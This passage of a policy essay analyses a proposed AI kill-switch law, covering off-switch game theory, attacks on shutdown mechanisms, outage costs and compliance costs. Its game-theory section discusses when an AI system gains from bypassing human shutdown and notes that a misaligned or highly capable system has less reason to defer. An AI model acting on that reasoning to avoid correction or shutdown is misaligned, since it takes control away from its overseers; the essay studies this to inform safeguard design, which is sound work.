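This is more than 2 when *e* is below 0.4, so a robot should wait unless it expects the human to be wrong more than 40% of the time.

The 40% limit is also the robot's own chance of being wrong if it goes ahead. With these payoffs, the robot should defer only to a human who errs less often than it would. The table shows what happens as the robot becomes more confident, when the human is wrong 5% of the time.

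| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting | Waiting is better if the human errs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 5.5 | 40% |
| 80% | 6 | 7.5 | 20% |
| 95% | 9 | 9 | 5% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.4 | 1% |
| 100% | 10 | 9.5 | Never |

A robot that is certain what it should do has nothing to learn from a human's decision. It loses nothing by deferring to a perfect human, but if the human might make a mistake, acting at once is the better choice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car knows what it should do, and it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch.

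Designers cannot solve this by making a system as uncertain as possible. A robot that is too uncertain asks about everything and gets little done, and the loss is larger when it has more actions to choose from, as the server agent does. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) found a similar result in a different version of the game, where a robot dealing with a human who sometimes errs leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain.

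*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows a further problem. The original game assumes that the human knows everything the AI knows. In the paper's example, a person wants to delete some files and knows whether the computer runs an old or a new operating system, while the AI knows only which of the two its code was written for. Both are equally likely. The right code is worth 3 on the old system and 5 on the new one. New code crashes the old system, for a loss of 5, and old code fails harmlessly on the new one, for a loss of 1.

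If the AI always asks first, the person cannot tell which code it has. Their best policy is to refuse on the old system and agree on the new one, for an average payoff of 1. If the AI runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to 1.75. The human therefore benefits when the AI sometimes acts without asking, even though the human is perfectly rational. An AI can always defer to someone who knows everything it knows, but Garber and colleagues also proved that telling the human more, without telling them everything, can make the AI defer less.

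These results assume that the AI's goal is to do what is good for the human. If training gave a system a different goal, it would not need the human's judgment, and its reason to avoid shutdown would not depend on how often people make mistakes. The game is therefore better as advice to designers than as a prediction about any existing model. A legislature also could not easily check how uncertain a model is.

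A law can require a switch that the system cannot reach. In the game, this removes the robot's option of bypassing the human, so its preferences matter much less. A backup at a different point helps for the same reason. Neither protection is absolute, and both get weaker as systems become more capable. The table suggests that the incentive to defer also weakens, because a system that is right more often than its overseers gains less from deferring to them. These weaknesses are a good argument for a capability cutoff above the band where the law relies on switches.

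### The switch as a target

A device that can stop a major AI service is useful to extortionists and hostile governments. Marlin warned that attackers might steal the switch, fake an order to use it, or hold it for ransom. Reason compares the bill to a 2010 proposal for an "internet kill switch," which its supporters abandoned partly because it might threaten speech and create a single point of failure.

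Some of this risk exists already, because a company that hosts a model can stop it, and so could an intruder with enough access to the company's systems. The law would add a channel for government orders, which someone could forge, and perhaps a standard design that shares the same flaw at every company. Both dangers are manageable if companies confirm each order through a second channel and the standards specify what a switch must do but not how to build it. The comparison with the internet is also loose, because stopping one company's model leaves people free to communicate and to use other models. Thierer is right, though, that a government power over an information service raises free speech questions.

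Redundant switches can make malicious shutdown more likely. Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance each year of taking over any one switch. With two switches, either of which can stop the system, the yearly chance of a malicious shutdown is about 2%. With three, two of which must agree, it falls to about 0.03%, assuming the break-ins are independent. If one administrator's password opens all three, the chance rises back to at least 1%. This is the same kind of common-cause failure that disables backups.

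Most malicious shutdowns would do the same damage as an ordinary outage, and companies could usually restart the model once they had locked the attacker out.

### What a shutdown costs the people who rely on the model

Outages give some idea of the disruption a kill switch could cause. On September 3, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all had problems starting early in the morning Pacific time and recovered within two to three hours, according to ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call*. SpaceX, which runs xAI's Grok, blamed a failure at its Memphis data center and apologized to the partners who rent computing power there. Anthropic rents computing power from SpaceX. Some users guessed that OpenAI then struggled because customers of the other two switched to it.

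A second AI provider may not work as a backup, because it may share a data center with the first or lack the capacity to serve everyone the first turns away. A government shutdown of a leading model would probably send far more customers to its competitors than an outage of a few hours did.

Outages are also common. Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026) describes an analysis by the measurement company Ookla of user-reported problems with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot. Ookla counted the days on which a service received more than ten times its usual number of reports. It found six in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026, or about one day in seven when each service's days are counted separately. Claude accounted for 39 of the 51. Ookla calculated each service's usual number from the whole period, so a service that gained many users would show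 more bad days even if it had become no less reliable. Still, companies evidently survive short interruptions, and a five-minute drill every six months would add little to those.

A longer stop came in April 2023, when Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks over privacy concerns. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) compared the activity of software developers in Italy with that of developers in France and Portugal, using data on 88,022 people from the code-sharing site GitHub. Losing ChatGPT cut the Italian developers' coding output by 6.4% and their uptake of new programming languages by 8.4%.

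Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) studied the same ban in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* and found no systematic effect on experienced developers' overall output. Less experienced developers were about 10% more likely to be active on GitHub in the first two working days. The studies conflict less than they seem to, because Kreitmeir and Raschky looked only at the four working days after the ban, while Bonabi and colleagues covered four months. Losing a chatbot for a few days may do little harm to a project that takes weeks.

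If developers lost 6.4% of their output, each would have lost about six hours of work over the 12 weekdays that Fable 5 was unavailable in June. That estimate is probably too low for 2026, because Italian developers kept access to GitHub Copilot, another coding tool, and in 2023 they used AI mostly for suggestions. Many companies now have agents that do whole tasks, and may have nobody left who knows how to take over. Kreitmeir and Raschky also found tentative evidence that people got around the Italian ban with virtual private networks, which hide a user's location. This would not work against a switch at the model developer's end, because it stops the model for everyone.

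The loss from shutting down a model depends heavily on what it was doing. A hospital that uses one to write up consultations can go back to typing. A bank that uses one to screen payments for fraud must either delay the payments or let them through unchecked. A power company whose agent balances the grid may be unable to stop it safely unless a substitute is ready to start at once.

Few companies seem ready for this. In a survey by Zapier, which sells software for connecting business programs, 47% of respondents said that losing their main AI vendor would stop at least one key business function from working properly, and another 27% relied on AI vendors for most or all of their operations. Bain, a consulting firm, found that 58% of those who had tried to migrate said it failed or took far more effort than expected. IT-Online reports that only 41% of respondents to a survey by the backup company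 Keepit had significantly changed their disaster recovery because of AI. All three firms sell help with the problem they measured, which is a reason for some doubt about the exact percentages.

The lack of preparation also weakens the switch, since an official may not dare to use it if hospitals would stop working. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) uses the term "slow capture" for a gradual loss of human control as important sectors come to depend on AI and people lose the skills to do without it. The paper's response to the most severe incidents includes shutting down power and production and accepting catastrophic collateral damage. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* would act earlier, by forbidding operators to create any dependence that blocks a safe shutdown.

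Redundancy answers this objection if the backup can take over the work. The AI Kill Switch Act does not require companies that use a model to have such a backup. A better rule would make hospitals, banks and utilities test a fallback every year, as many already do for power cuts. It would cost the most for small firms, which are the least able to pay for a second provider.

### What compliance would cost

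No one appears to have published an estimate of what the AI Kill Switch Act would cost companies. A rough calculation suggests that the switches would be cheap. If a developer employed 20 engineers at $500,000 a year each to build, test and staff them, it would spend $10 million a year. That is 2% of revenue for the smallest company the bill covers and 0.05% for one with $20 billion in revenue. If the larger company lost all its revenue during two five-minute drills a year, it would lose about $380,000 in sales.

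One long shutdown could cost far more. If its revenue stopped completely, the same company would lose almost $1 billion in 18 days, the length of the June shutdown. Subscribers might keep paying, so the loss could be smaller. Lawmakers who want to limit the cost should worry more about how often officials use the switch by mistake than about the engineering requirements.

The rule might also encourage some investment. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio told ITPro that companies invest more readily when they know what the safety standards are. Safety rules for aircraft and medicines seem to have had this effect, although Barlet offered no figures for AI.

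### A legal minimum that becomes the maximum

Thierer also worries that developers would meet the government's standard and stop there instead of competing to be safer. He calls this "a sort of false baseline of safety." His example is commercial drones. American regulators demanded years of approvals and paperwork, while China was more permissive and came to dominate the market.

The drone case shows that strict rules can slow an industry, but it is not evidence that a minimum standard makes companies less careful. Knight Capital is better evidence for that claim, because its reviewers did little more than check its existing controls.

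Whether a minimum standard does harm depends on how good companies' switches are without one. Suppose three developers have switches that fail one time in 10, one time in 100 and one time in 1,000. If each has one emergency, the expected number of failures is 0.111. If the law then sets a minimum standard of one failure in 100, and Thierer is completely right, the best developer lets its switch get ten times worse. The expected number of failures still falls to 0.03, because nearly all the danger came from the worst switch.

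The result reverses if the law exempts the worst developer, perhaps because its revenue is too low. That developer's switch still fails one time in 10 and the best developer has relaxed, so the expected number of failures rises to 0.12. The revenue threshold in the AI Kill Switch Act could have this effect if a weak laboratory falls below it.

Most companies that give AI agents their passwords seem to make little voluntary effort that a legal minimum could discourage. A survey by the software company Kiteworks, which ITPro reported, found that 79% of 459 security and compliance professionals worked at organizations without a tested way to shut down an AI agent in real time. Kiteworks had predicted 60%. These are companies that use agents, and the large developers are probably better prepared.

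Thierer's objection does apply to a minimum requirement that is easy to meet on paper. Because the AI Kill Switch Act sets no reliability standard, a company could advertise that it complies even if nobody has tested its switch. Publishing the results of yearly tests would let customers compare developers, and a company that stopped its models in ten seconds could win business from one that took an hour.
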